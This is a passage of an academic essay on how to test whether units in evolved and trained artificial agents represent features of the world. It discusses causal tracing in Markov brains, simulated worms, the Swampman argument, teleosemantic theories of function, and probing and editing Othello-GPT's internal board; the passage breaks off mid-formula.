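$$\alpha(x_{t-1}, y_t) = \min_{\Psi}\, \log_2 \frac{\pi(x_{t-1} \mid y_t)}{\pi(x_{t-1} \mid y_t)_{\Psi}}$$

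where $\Psi$ is a way of dividing the outcome and its candidate cause into parts and treating the parts as independent. The minimum selects the division that loses least. If $\alpha$ is still positive, the motors' joint state says more about the candidate cause than their separate states do.

### A motor with two inputs

Suppose a motor node M fires only if a sensor S and a memory node H were both on at the previous step. Both were on, and M fired. Together, S and H could have been in four states, only one of which makes M fire.

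| Candidate cause | Probability beforehand | Probability given that M fired | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| S on | 1/2 | 1 | 1 bit |
| H on | 1/2 | 1 | 1 bit |
| S and H both on | 1/4 | 1 | 2 bits |

The cause is therefore the pair. The result depends on the three states that did not occur (the counterfactuals), because none of them would have made M fire. If M fired regardless of its inputs, knowing that it had fired would not change any of the probabilities, and every $\alpha$ would be 0.

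Suppose S was on, H was off, and M stayed off. Three of the four states keep M off, and H is off in two of them. The probability that H was off therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and $\alpha = \log_2(4/3) \approx 0.415$ bits. The probability that S was on falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so S being on did not cause M to stay off. S and H together also get 0.415 bits, but H alone is the smaller set, so the cause of the agent's failure to move is that its memory node, H, was off.

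If S and H were both off, each gets 0.415 bits, and the method does not determine which was the cause. Changing one node at a time would miss both, as it does with other redundant units.

Because the calculation weights all previous states equally, a node can be part of the cause of every movement without ever varying, even though a node that never varies can't track anything. For example, if H is on in every state the agent ever enters, like unit C in the four-unit agent, then in practice M follows S. But the calculation includes the states in which H is off, so it still identifies the pair as the cause, with 2 bits. Albantakis and colleagues defend equal weights on the reasonable ground that how often a state occurs should make no difference to what caused what on a particular occasion.

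### From one step to a chain

One agent in the 2019 study moved right at step 15, with its left motor off and its right motor on. The left motor was off because the right sensor and hidden node D were both on, a cause with a strength of 1.415 bits. The right motor was on because the right sensor was on and hidden nodes B and C were off, a cause with a strength of 0.415 bits. The joint state of the motors added 0.415 bits from the same three nodes. The left sensor connects to both motors, but it was not part of any of these causes. At step 32 the agent moved right again, and the left sensor being off was part of the cause. Lesioning the left sensor would have shown only its average importance across moments like these.

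To trace the causes further back, Juel and colleagues take all the nodes that were part of any cause and treat their states as the new outcome. They find the causes of that outcome one step earlier, and repeat. The trace ends after 15 steps, or sooner if only sensors are left, because the environment sets the sensors.

For example, suppose that in the agent with nodes S, H and M, H is on whenever S or H was on at the previous step. If S is on at step 1, off at steps 2 and 3, and on again at step 4, then M fires at step 5.

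1. M fired at step 5 because S and H were both on at step 4 (2 bits).
2. H was on at step 4 because H was on at step 3 (0.415 bits). S was off at step 3, so it did not contribute.
3. H was on at step 3 because H was on at step 2 (0.415 bits).
4. H was on at step 2 because S was on at step 1 (0.415 bits).

The movement therefore goes back to two sensor readings three steps apart, with H as the link between them.

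Some traces stop before reaching a sensor, because a node that is on regardless of what happened before has no cause under this definition. A node that keeps itself on from the start of the trial can extend the trace to the full 15 steps without storing anything about the block. A long trace is therefore not enough to show that the agent remembers something about its environment.

A more basic difficulty is that the cause of a cause may not be a cause of the final outcome. Suppose node P copies S, node Q does the opposite of S, and M fires if either P or Q is on. M fires whatever S does, but if S was on, the trace finds that P caused M to fire and that S caused P to be on. Juel and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers still debate whether causation is transitive. With evolved agents, an experimenter can change the sensor reading at the start of the chain and rerun the trial to see whether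 the agent still makes the same movement.

### How much comes from inside

Juel and colleagues evolved 50 populations of 100 agents for 30,000 generations in each of the three conditions, then took one agent from each population. In the baseline condition, 49 of the 50 agents scored at least 80%, and in the hard task 48 did. With one sensor, only 11 did, and the researchers mostly used those 11 for comparison.

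To measure how far a movement was caused from within the agent, the strength of each cause is divided equally among its nodes. For the move at step 15, the hidden nodes get half of the 1.415-bit cause and two-thirds of each of the two 0.415-bit causes. Their share is about 1.26 of the total 2.25 bits, or 56%.

| Compared with baseline | One sensor | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Direct causes: strength from hidden nodes | higher | lower |
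| Direct causes: hidden nodes' share | higher | similar |
| Direct causes: number of nodes involved | lower | higher |
| Traced causes: total strength | higher | higher |
| Traced causes: hidden nodes' share | higher | similar |
| Traced causes: length of the trace | longer | longer |

The researchers expected hidden nodes to contribute more in both more difficult conditions. This was true of the traced causes but not of the direct causes. They suggest that an agent in the hard task has to choose among the same few movements for four sizes of block, so each choice depends on more sensors and more hidden nodes. An agent with one sensor has to use memory to make up for the missing sensor.

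Hidden nodes have a larger share of the causes in the one-sensor agents partly because these agents have fewer sensors. If causes were spread evenly across the sensors and the four hidden nodes that could be causes, the hidden nodes would get 67% in the baseline network, which has two sensors, and 80% in a network with one. Juel and colleagues correct the length of the trace for the number of nodes, but not the share. One could check how much this matters by evolving agents whose second sensor repeats the first, because they would have as many nodes as the baseline agents but no more information than the one-sensor agents.

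Another possible objection is that the causal analysis only reflects the agents' wiring. Juel and colleagues reply that the density of connections to the motors hardly differed between conditions, while the strengths of the causes did. This reply works well for the direct causes but less well for the traced causes, because the density of connections among the hidden nodes was lowest in the baseline condition and highest with one sensor, the same order as in the traced results. Denser connections give a trace more routes to follow, which might be enough to explain the longer traces.

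The evidence on fitness is mixed. With one sensor, restricting the analysis to agents that scored above 80% changed all the traced measures, and the strengths were clearly higher than in the baseline condition only after this restriction. This suggests that success with one sensor depends on a longer internal history, though the evidence comes from 11 agents.

Later work suggests that agents do not generally need a large internal share to succeed. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, analyzed 97 agents that had evolved to follow a path with symbols marking the turns. The symbols had fixed meanings in one version of the task, and their meanings changed between trials in two others. All 97 agents completed every training path, yet the hidden nodes' share of the direct causes varied widely within each version. Albantakis attributes this variation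 to differences in how the agents solved the task. The share seems to reflect an agent's method but to be a poor measure of its performance.

### The choice of nodes

The cause that the analysis finds also depends on what the experimenter counts as a node. In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) took the best agent from Task 4, which has three hidden nodes and gets 97.7% of its trials right. They designed a second version in which each hidden node and motor is a circuit of 10 to 17 logic gates. The two versions behave identically. In the second version, chains of events in single gates precede every movement, but they report that each chain accounts for only part of the movement. They found a cause of the whole movement only when they treated each circuit as one node.

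They take this as evidence against the view that only the smallest parts of a system have real causal power. Whether or not they are right, the finding matters when planning a swap test. A gate deep inside one of these circuits might carry little information and have little effect, while the circuit's output stores something the agent needs. An experimenter who tested only single gates could miss what the output stores.

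### A cause without a feature

Suppose the trace shows that an agent moved right because node D was on. D might store the block's direction, its size, whether it was over the right sensor a moment ago, or just a decision to go right. Tracing D back to a sensor doesn't show which of these it stores, because a single sensor reading is compatible with blocks of several sizes moving in either direction.

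The 2014 study shows how easily an observer can read a meaning into an agent's internal states. In the best agent from Task 4, hidden nodes A and C are both on while the agent follows a block to the right. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that this combination could mean "keep going right". It could equally mean "the block is moving right", because the agent and the block both move right while the agent is following it. They leave a detailed interpretation to other work. Hope's circle-catching agent had the same ambiguity between a shape and the agent's response to it.

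The method finds the causes of mistakes in the same way as the causes of successes, so a node's share of the causes does not measure its adaptive contribution. In the four-unit agent, the method would exclude unit B, which affects nothing, but it would count unit C as a cause of every movement.

### Joining causes to tracking

Causal tracing can still improve the two-part test, because it shows when a node matters. An experimenter could combine it with a measure of tracking on a single baseline agent:

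1. Run every trial and record all the nodes. For each hidden node, measure the information about the block's direction that it adds to the current sensor readings, as in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*.
2. Find the causes of every movement, and mark the steps at which each hidden node is part of one.
3. Measure each node's information about direction again, using only the marked steps.
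4. At a marked step, give the node the value it has in a trial with the same sensor readings but a block moving the other way. Let the trial continue, and check whether the agent moves as it would for that block.

Step 3 is needed because D could track the block's direction and help to cause movements, but never at the same time, and an average over the whole trial can hide this. For example, D might match the direction only at chance level for the first ten steps of a trial, then perfectly for the next ten. Over all 20 steps, it would match 75% of the time and carry about 0.19 bits. At the marked steps, it would carry 0 bits if it helped to cause movements only during the first ten steps, and 1 bit if it did so only during the last ten.

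To distinguish the block's direction from the agent's own movement, the experimenter should include large blocks, which the agent has to avoid. If a large block moves right and the agent moves left to avoid it, a node that stores the block's direction should have a different value from a node that stores the agent's movement.

Tracing also helps in studying natural errors. With four hidden nodes and about 35 steps per trial, an agent has about 140 node values that might have caused it to miss a block. Tracing back from the wrong movement would reduce these to a short list. The experimenter could then correct each value on the list to test whether it was a misrepresentation.

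The causal analysis takes much more computation as the network grows. Each added binary node doubles the number of states, just as it doubles the number of possible lesion combinations. The number of candidate causes grows just as fast, from 63 for six input nodes to over a million for 20. *What Caused What?* acknowledges that an exhaustive analysis is feasible only in rather small systems, and the Center for Sleep and Consciousness' *Actual Causation* page lists practical approximations as a goal. For networks with continuous values, such as Beer's and Hope's, researchers would also need to sort the values into bins first.

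For a larger agent, reversing the order would take less computation. Measuring what each node tracks requires only recordings, and swapping one node at a time requires one extra set of trials per node. The experimenter could use these results to choose a few nodes, then trace causes among them while holding the rest of the network at its recorded values. The trace would miss any cause that runs through the fixed nodes, but it would have to cover only the possible states of the chosen nodes.

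## Food-seeking creatures, and whether function depends on history

The block-catching agents need memory because different blocks can produce the same sensor readings. A creature that finds food by smell with a single sensor also needs memory, because one reading gives the strength of the smell where the creature is but not the direction in which it gets stronger. In *Evolving artificial minds and brains*, Mandik, Collins and Vereschagin evolved simulated worms that faced this problem. Beer and other critics of representation had based their case on very simple behaviour. Mandik and his co-authors also chose a simple behaviour, but concluded that the best explanation of it involves representations.

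### Worms with one sensor

A worm with a sensor on each side can steer by turning towards the stronger reading. A worm with only one sensor has to compare the current reading with an earlier one. Mandik and colleagues compare this to walking in thick fog. You can't see which way the fog thins, but if it is thinner than it was a minute ago, you are probably heading out of it.

The worms are modelled on the nematode *C. elegans*, which has four chemical sensors but seems to navigate as if it had one. It can still find the source of a chemical without the two sensors in its tail, and the two in its head are too close together to detect a useful difference in concentration.

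Ferrée and Lockery had already trained a five-neuron network to steer a simulated worm, and had worked out the rule it followed:

$$\text{turning rate} = b + k_0\,C + k_1\frac{dC}{dt} + k_2\frac{d^2C}{dt^2} + \dots$$

Here $C$ is the concentration at the sensor, $b$ is a constant bias towards one side, and the $k$s are fixed weights. With only the first two terms, the worm circled its starting point. Adding the third term, which depends on how fast the concentration is changing, made it swim towards the source, even without the second term.

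Mandik and colleagues object that the rule doesn't explain how the network computes the rate of change. They suggest that the network's recurrent (feedback) connections keep a trace of earlier readings.

To test this, they used Framsticks, a program that simulates bodies in three dimensions. One part of each worm's network drove it forward by sending a regular wave of activity along its muscles. The other part steered it with one sensory neuron, three interneurons and one output neuron. The researchers designed the body and the wiring by hand, and only the connection strengths could mutate. Fitness was the distance a worm travelled in its lifetime. Food extended a worm's life by restoring its energy, so both swimming fast and finding food raised its fitness.

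They evolved four populations of each of three designs for 240 million steps. They plot the average distances in a graph and describe the outcome in words:

| Design | Sensor | Recurrent connections | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | yes | yes | swam towards food and stayed near it, which extended their lives |
| Blind | no | yes | swam fast, but found food only by bumping into it |
| Feed-forward | yes | no | gained no advantage from the sensor |

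### Three kinds of representation

Mandik and colleagues infer that a successful worm has sensory and memory representations, and that it steers by combining them. The sensory neuron's activity represents the current concentration, and the signals on the recurrent connections represent the past concentration. They also count the output neuron's activity as a motor representation, whose content is a level of muscle contraction.

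The comparison is good evidence that these worms need both the sensor and the recurrent connections. The blind worms had recurrent connections too but could not find food, which suggests that the connections do not help simply by improving swimming movements.

The experiment is weaker evidence about what the recurrent signals carry, because it compared designs that had evolved separately, and the paper reports no recordings from single neurons or interventions on them. The signals might carry the past concentration, as Mandik and colleagues propose, or a rate of change that the network has already computed.

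A swap test could distinguish these possibilities. The experimenter would record the recurrent signals while a worm swims from a concentration of 4 to one of 5, then write them into another trial at a moment when the sensor reads 3. If the signals store a past concentration of about 4, the worm should react as though the smell were fading, and turn. If they store only that the concentration is rising, it should keep going.

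The failure of the feed-forward worms shows only that feed-forward networks of the kind tested did not evolve to solve the problem, not that memory requires recurrent connections. A slow unit keeps a trace of its earlier input even without feedback, and a network with a short path and a long path from the sensor can compare readings from two moments.

We learn least about motor representations from the comparison, because all three designs had an output neuron. A motor command causes the contraction it is supposed to represent, whereas a sensory state is caused by what it represents. Mandik and colleagues accept that an information-based account must treat the two differently.

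### Must the states mirror the world's structure?

Mandik and colleagues also argue, more ambitiously, that a neural state can represent a concentration only if it carries information about that concentration, and that it can carry this information only if neural states are isomorphic to concentrations. An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching between two sets that preserves the relations within each set. In a thermometer, for example, each height of the mercury matches one temperature, and a taller column always matches a higher temperature.

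Here are two ways a unit could respond to three concentrations:

| Concentration | Unit with ordered values | Unit with scrambled values |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| High | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If the three concentrations are equally common, both units carry $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits about them. Only the first preserves their order, so a unit can carry information without that kind of isomorphism.

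The scrambled unit still preserves identity, since the same value always goes with the same concentration, just as the numbers on a sports team's shirts identify players without ranking them by size. But if preserving identity is enough for isomorphism, every one-to-one code is isomorphic, and the claim of isomorphism adds very little to the requirement of information.

Mandik and colleagues therefore rely mainly on an argument about evolution. They say a code that carried information without being isomorphic to what it represents would be "incredibly difficult, if not impossible" to evolve or learn. Concentrations and levels of neural activity both have a natural order. If one level of activity can carry information about one concentration, they argue, a slightly higher level can carry information about a slightly higher concentration.

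Their simulations don't test this argument. Only the connection strengths could mutate, so evolution could not have produced a sensor with scrambled responses. None of the three designs had information without order, so we can't tell from the success of the recurrent worms whether order mattered. A direct test would give some worms a scrambled sensor and let them evolve. If they eventually found food as well as the others but took more generations, order would be helpful but not necessary.

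Markov brains are a problem for the claim because their gates look up results in a table. Two binary nodes could store four block sizes as 00, 01, 10 and 11 in any of 24 arrangements, and a suitable gate could read any of them. In Juel and colleagues' hard task, agents had to catch blocks of sizes 1 and 4 and avoid those of sizes 2 and 3. A node that stored only this distinction would give the smallest and largest blocks the same value. Mandik and colleagues could say that the node represents the two groups, but the groups can't be ordered by block size, so there would be no order to preserve.

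Their argument gives a good reason to expect ordered codes in networks whose units respond smoothly to a smoothly varying quantity, as in Hope's number agent, but it doesn't show that every evolved representation must have an ordered code.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

The two-part test requires a unit's effect on behaviour to be adaptive because of what the unit tracks. This could mean either that the effect raises fitness now or that selection favoured it in the past because it raised fitness then.

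Whether a trait is useful now can differ from whether it was useful when it spread. In the foragers with a position sensor, the command neuron's response to the southwest corner had probably spread because it was useful, but it stopped being useful when the researchers moved the food. A link between a unit and behaviour might also spread by luck, then become useful when a later mutation changes something else in the network.

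The shuffle test measures the effect on fitness now. To test the history, an experimenter can use the saved line of descent:

1. Run the swap test on each ancestor in turn, and find the first one in which the unit steers behaviour to suit the feature.
2. Compare this agent's genome with its parent's. If there are several new mutations, add each to the parent separately to find the one that created the link.
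3. Restart evolution from that generation many times with different random numbers, and count how often the agent's descendants take over the population.
4. Repeat the replays without the mutation. Then repeat them with the mutation but with the unit's values shuffled in the agent and all its descendants.

In a population of 100 equally fit agents, any one agent's descendants will eventually take over in about 1% of replays. If an agent's descendants take over in 150 of 1,000 replays with the mutation but only 20 without it, selection favoured the mutation. If shuffling the unit's values also reduces the number to 20 or fewer, the advantage depended on those values matching the feature. If the number stays at 150, the mutation spread for some other reason, such as driving the motors more steadily.

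These replays show why the link first spread, but selection can also preserve a link that arose by chance. To check for this, the experimenter would break the link in later ancestors and see whether their fitness fell.

This is more informative than a graph showing that tracking and fitness rose together over the generations, because it isolates one mutation and one of its effects. But for Mandik's worms, a replay could only be used to investigate the strengths of the recurrent connections. The researchers put the connections there, so selection can't explain their presence.

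### A copy without a history

Teleosemantic theories explain representation by biological function, and most of them define function by past selection. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, would talk, find his way around and answer questions just as Davidson would. But he has no ancestors and no past, so theories that define function this way imply that nothing in him represents anything. Many philosophers find this hard to accept.

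A simulation could produce an actual chance duplicate of an evolved agent. If a genome consists of 20 binary digits, there are about a million possible genomes, so a random number generator will match a particular evolved agent's genome about once in a million attempts. (Copying the agent's file wouldn't count, because the copy's genome would still come from the original's selection history.) The evolved agent and its duplicate would differ only in their history, so they would give identical results in every recording, lesion, shuffle and swap.

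The philosopher Ruth Millikan replies that Swampman is not a counterexample, because a scientific category has to group things that are alike for a reason. People resemble one another because they share an evolutionary history, whereas Swampman resembles us only because the thought experiment stipulates it. She concludes that he is neither a member of our species nor an example of a representing system.

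*What really lives in the swamp?*, a paper forthcoming in *Philosophy of Science*, accepts this reply but defends another use of Swampman. It uses him to test whether explanations in cognitive science depend on selection history, without claiming that he has representations. The test is to remove the history and check whether the explanations still work. Researchers who study frogs use the same reasoning when they replace a fly with a piece of cardboard. If the frog still snaps at it, the fly's missing features weren't needed to trigger the response, and the objection that cardboard isn't prey is irrelevant.

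In the paper's thought experiment, Davidson is sent to one laboratory and Swampman to another, and the scientists aren't told which is which. Each team could explain its subject's memory or navigation equally well, using the same methods and appealing to representations in the same way. If so, those explanations don't rely on selection history. And if we should define representation by its role in such explanations, the definition shouldn't mention history either.

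Some defenders of the historical view reply that Swampman starts to acquire a history at once, because learning also selects among his internal states. The paper's answer is to test him earlier, before this learning takes place. The complication does not arise for an agent whose connections stay fixed during its life.

I think the argument works for questions about how an agent does something, because both laboratories would obtain the same data from the evolved agent and its double. It works less well for explaining why the agent has a unit that tracks food. The evolved agent may have the unit because ancestors with it left more descendants, whereas the double has it by chance. The paper allows that selection history matters to why the unit is there, but treats that question as separate from explaining a capacity by representations. A defender of teleosemantics would have to show that the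 two are not separate.

### Function without history, and a dilemma

In *Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?*, Rosa Cao tries to tie function to selection without appealing to history. She proposes that a trait's function is what the trait is under selection pressure to do. That depends on the fitness landscape, which gives the fitness of each possible variant of an organism in its environment. Variants near a peak in the landscape tend to move towards it, and what a trait does at the peak determines its function in the variants nearby. The evolved agent and its chance double share a position in the same landscape, so their units have the same functions.

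Cao's proposal allows for malfunction, which a simple measure of present benefit does not. If a mutation reverses the four-unit agent's motor connections, unit A's adaptive contribution becomes negative. But the opposite mutation would return the agent to a peak where A guides it to food, so under the proposal A still has the function of guiding the agent to food, and the agent is failing to carry out that function.

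Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that theories of function that don't rely on history have only two options, both bad. One of his main targets is Bence Nanay's theory that a state represents something relevant to action if carrying information about it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Whether it would contribute depends on the rest of the body and on the environment.

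If representation depends on an organism's actual circumstances, the organism can lose its representations too easily. Hundertmark gives the example of an animal in a sheltered breeding programme, where nothing it does affects its fitness. The animal would have none of the representations that Nanay's theory describes. Nanay uses these representations to distinguish actions from mere movements, so on his theory the animal could not act at all.

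The alternative is to ask what would happen under standard conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because the standard conditions for dissolving don't include the film. But Hundertmark argues that for an organism, standard conditions are those in which its body and surroundings work as designed. In biology, design refers to past selection, so the theory still depends on history.

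We face the same choice with the foragers that have a position sensor. Once the food has been moved, the command neuron's response to the southwest corner brings little or no benefit, so if function depends on actual conditions, the response has lost its function. It would regain that function if someone moved the food back. We could instead treat the original layout as standard, but the obvious reason to choose that layout is that the foragers evolved in it.

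Hundertmark does not discuss Cao's proposal, and the dilemma seems to affect it only partly. Damage to an agent does not change the nearby peak, so a damaged agent can keep its functions. But a change in the environment changes the landscape. Cao would have to accept that moving the food immediately changes what the neuron is for, or explain which environment counts without referring to the past.

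In a simulation, the researcher can choose an environment and measure how much an agent benefits there from a unit that guides it to food, whether or not the agent evolved in that environment. The choice depends on the question being asked. This may not satisfy a philosopher who wants function to be independent of our interests, but it is enough to test the unit's present effect. Finding out whether selection favoured the unit for that effect requires tracing the agent's line of descent.

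### When selection favours tracking the world

Selection does not always favour detailed tracking. Donald Hoffman and colleagues argue that evolution favours perception tuned to fitness over accurate perception. If two situations call for the same response, an organism with limited capacity gains nothing by telling them apart. Berke and colleagues replied in 2022 that organisms use the same senses for many tasks, and a distinction that is useless for one task may be essential for another. They supported this with simulations, and Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* provides a mathematical proof.

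In the model, the world has a finite number of states, and an encoding assigns each state to one of $M$ internal percepts. A task $f$ assigns a number to every state, and the agent has to estimate that number from the percept alone. Tasks are drawn from a distribution $\mu$. The crucial assumption is that the encoding stays the same for every task, and only the agent's response to a percept can change.

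The distance between two states $w_1$ and $w_2$ is the average squared difference between their values across tasks:

$$\sigma^2(w_1,w_2) = \mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mu}\big[(f(w_1)-f(w_2))^2\big]$$

The tasks separate the two states if this is greater than zero, that is, if there is a positive probability of meeting a task on which their values differ. Dalla Riva proves that an encoding achieves zero error if and only if it gives different percepts to the two states in every separated pair. This is possible only if $M$ is at least the number of groups formed by putting together states that the tasks do not separate.

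For example, suppose an animal encounters four salt levels equally often. One task is to judge whether the level is healthy, and the other is to judge whether it is on the high side:

| Salt level | Healthy? | High? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

Two percepts are enough for the first task alone, one for levels 0 and 3 and one for levels 1 and 2. An animal with this encoding can tell that something is wrong but not whether it needs more salt or less. Every pair of levels differs on at least one of the two tasks, so an animal that faces both needs four percepts. If it keeps the original two and the tasks are equally common, its average squared error is 0 on the first task and 1/4 on the second, or 1/8 overall, which is the lowest overall error possible with two percepts.

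Evolution may not reach the best encoding that the theorem identifies. Dalla Riva shows that, in a large population and under some further conditions, selection leads to the best encoding that mutations can reach from the starting point. The advantage of separating two states must also outweigh the mutations that keep merging them. In simulations with 11 states and 11 percepts, about 63% of agents ended with a different percept for every state when the tasks separated all pairs well. The figure was about 17% when the closest pair was less well separated, and near zero in the other four families of tasks, whose closest pairs were closer still. Many of the agents that merged states still had low error, because those states hardly differed on any task.

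Aharonov-Barki's foragers illustrate the assumption of a fixed encoding. They use the same sensors to explore and to graze, while the command neuron changes how the motors respond to the readings. But most agents in this field evolved to do only one task. The theorem gives no reason to expect their units to track anything beyond what that task requires, so it is not a defect if a unit ignores an obvious feature of an object.

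The theorem also bears on the claim about isomorphism, because swapping the percepts' labels does not change the error in Dalla Riva's model. Selection therefore favours keeping certain states distinct, but not any particular order among the percepts. This is partly because the model lets an agent attach any response to any percept, as a lookup table would. In a network of smoothly responding units, an ordered code helps because a small disturbance to a unit's value leads to a response suited to a similar state of the world. With a scrambled code, the same disturbance could make a worm respond to a low concentration as though it were high.

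## The same test on trained networks

Most neural networks in use today are trained by gradient descent rather than evolved. A training program measures a network's error on some examples, calculates how a small change to each connection would affect that error, and adjusts every connection slightly to reduce it. The program repeats these steps many times. The two-part test needs only recordings, interventions and a score, so an experimenter can also apply it to these networks. But trained networks are usually much larger than evolved agents, which makes it harder to decide which internal state to test.

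### A maze agent with a narrow view

Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, studied an agent that crosses mazes it has never seen. Each maze is a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles in about 30% of its cells. The agent sees only the 3-by-3 block of cells around it, and its memory is a recurrent layer of 128 units. When the agent reaches the goal, the program returns it to the start but leaves the values of these units unchanged, so the agent can use what it learned on earlier trips. In 10,000 new mazes, the agent reached the goal 96% of the time, and its final path scored 0.92 for optimality.

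The method that set the agent's connections shares features with both evolution and gradient descent. In each generation, the program made 100,000 slightly altered copies of one central network, tested them all on 200 new mazes and ranked them mainly by the length of their final paths. It then used the rankings to adjust the central network. The copies' performance therefore shaped the connections, as in evolution, but no copy had descendants of its own.

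Li and Liu wanted to know whether the hidden state, meaning the values of the 128 units, reflects the geometry of the maze. They turned each path into a picture of 21 by 21 pixels, bright along the path and darker further away, so that similar paths gave similar pictures. They then compared the hidden states with the pictures by canonical correlation analysis. For a hidden state $h$ and a picture $r$, this method finds the weights $a$ and $b$ that give the highest correlation between two weighted sums:

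$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,b}\ \text{corr}(a \cdot h,\ b \cdot r)$$

It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. Each pair is called a mode. The first ten modes all had correlations above 0.8.

This method can easily produce high correlations because it searches for the weights that fit best. With 4,000 samples, a number Li and Liu give as an example, it would find a correlation of about 0.5 in the first mode even if the 128 unit values and 441 pixels were all independent noise. The controls are therefore important. In random networks, Li and Liu report correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2. In another control, they tied part of the hidden state to the agent's actions and randomized the rest. Correlations stayed strong in the first few modes and dropped sharply only in the later ones.

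### The maze or the path

The second control suggests that the first few modes may reflect little more than the agent's actions. The pictures show the agent's path but not the obstacles. The path depends on the obstacles, and Li and Liu think some of the matching pixels correspond to the obstacles' positions. But an agent that had stored only a sequence of moves would follow the same path and could produce similar correlations.

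The way they collected the hidden states adds to this problem. They repeatedly fed the network a fixed sequence of views, starting each run from a random hidden state, and kept hidden states only from the runs in which its outputs matched the recorded moves.

Hope's circle-catching agent raised the same difficulty, because its units might have stored either the shape or the response to it. Here, an experimenter could compare mazes that have the same best path but different obstacles elsewhere. The agent's state should differ between these mazes if it stores the layout, but not if it stores only the moves. The experimenter could also block a familiar route after several trips. An agent that had stored the layout could go straight to a gap it had seen earlier, but one that had stored only its moves would have to search for a new route.

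Li and Liu also intervened on the hidden state. They gave the agent the hidden state that went with the best path through its maze and measured how long it took to settle on a route. They then repeated this with some of the information randomized. The typical times, read from the peaks of their distributions, were:

| Intervention | Steps to settle on a route |
|---|---|
| None | about 250 |
| Hidden state from the best path | about 50 |
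| The same, with only the high-correlation dimensions preserved | about 50 |
| The same, with the high-correlation dimensions randomized | about 250 |

A "dimension" here is a weighted combination of units. The results are good evidence that the dimensions they selected account for whatever the agent gains from the new hidden state. As a further control, they supplied random signals or dimensions with low correlations, and these hardly helped the agent.

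The paper's introduction makes a stronger claim, that disturbing the selected dimensions doubles the path length and halves the success rate. The results section gives no such figures. It says performance "collapses" when those dimensions are randomized, but the time to settle only returns to that of an agent that received no help.

Supplying a good hidden state, like correcting a unit after an error, tests whether the right internal state improves performance. The swap test would instead use a hidden state from a different maze. If the agent then tried to follow the other maze's route, even where obstacles blocked it, that would show that the state steers the agent. The experimenter would still need the mazes with matching paths to tell whether the state stores a layout or a list of moves.

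### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

An earlier experiment came closer to a swap test. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. The model received no description of the rules or the board, but it learned to predict mostly legal moves. The researchers then trained probes to read from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time (Goldstein and Levinstein, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, 2024).

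Goldstein and Levinstein explain that this was not enough, because the activity might have recorded only the moves, and a powerful probe could have learned the rules of Othello and computed the board from those moves. The researchers therefore edited the activity to correspond to a different board, for example by changing the colour of one disc. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the edited board.

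As in a swap test, the input fitted one state of the world, the internal activity fitted another, and the behaviour followed the activity. However, a swap copies a value from a real run, whereas these researchers used a probe to construct the new value. Sometimes there may be no alternative, because changing one disc can create a position that no legal game would reach, leaving no run to copy the activity from.

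Othello-GPT also shows a limit of $R$, which measures how much information internal states add to the current sensor readings. The model's input at each step is the full list of moves so far, which determines both the board and the model's internal activity. $R$ would therefore be 0, as it is for a camera's chip, even though the activity seems to hold the board in a form the model can use more easily. $R$ doesn't measure what the model has worked out from its input, which is what we want to know for Othello-GPT.

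Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose criteria that can handle this case. A network contains a "world model" if a simple function, such as a weighted sum, can turn its internal state into a simplified description of the world. They add three conditions:

- Learned: no comparably simple function could get the same description directly from the input.
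- Emergent: no comparably simple function could get it from the output.
- Causal: the description helps to determine some aspect of the output, so an experimenter who changes the internal state can predict the effect.

The first condition serves a similar purpose to the correction in $R$, but it excludes only what is easy to read from the input, not everything the input determines. For example, statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of facts such as which city is the capital of which country, so finding these facts in a network that receives such statistics would not show that the network had learned them.

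Li and colleagues cite later studies showing that Othello-GPT relies on "a variety of brittle heuristics" as well as a representation of the board. They say that an approximate match should count as evidence for a world model that explains only part of a network's behaviour. An experimenter should therefore expect some edits to fail, and should report the kinds of position in which they fail as well as the average result.

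The philosophical paper *Representation in large language models* proposes another standard, under which a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the conditions don't disrupt it, even if it is unsuccessful. For example, someone who consistently holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round is still using the map, even though they will reliably get lost.

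If the four-unit agent's motor connections were reversed, unit A would probably still count as a representation on this account, but the two-part test would exclude it because its adaptive contribution would be negative. The two standards should rarely disagree about Othello-GPT, since tracking the board correctly helps it predict legal moves.

### Does training count as selection?

Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that training is enough like evolution to satisfy theories that base representation on a history of selection. This is plausible for gradient descent, which in one respect ties changes to their effects more directly than evolution does. In evolution, a useless unit can spread along with a useful mutation, but gradient descent adjusts each connection according to that connection's effect on the error. If a unit affects nothing, like unit B, the error doesn't change its incoming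 connections.

But Othello-GPT's training rewarded it for predicting moves, so its internal board may have the function of representing the position, or just of supporting good predictions. In the training games, the two always went together. The same question arose about the southwest corner and the food for the foragers with a position sensor. Gradient descent clearly explains why a state persisted, but not which of two descriptions is correct when both fit the training data.

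### Information and damage in small classifiers

The information a unit carries and the damage from removing it can be unrelated, as they were for unit D. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, examined how the two are related in networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. They studied three hidden layers of five units each, in ten separately trained networks. The units' values were limited to eight levels, so their information about the digits could be calculated exactly for the training images.

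For each unit $X_i$ they calculated

$$v_i = \frac{I(X_i; Y \mid X_{-i})}{I(X;Y)}$$

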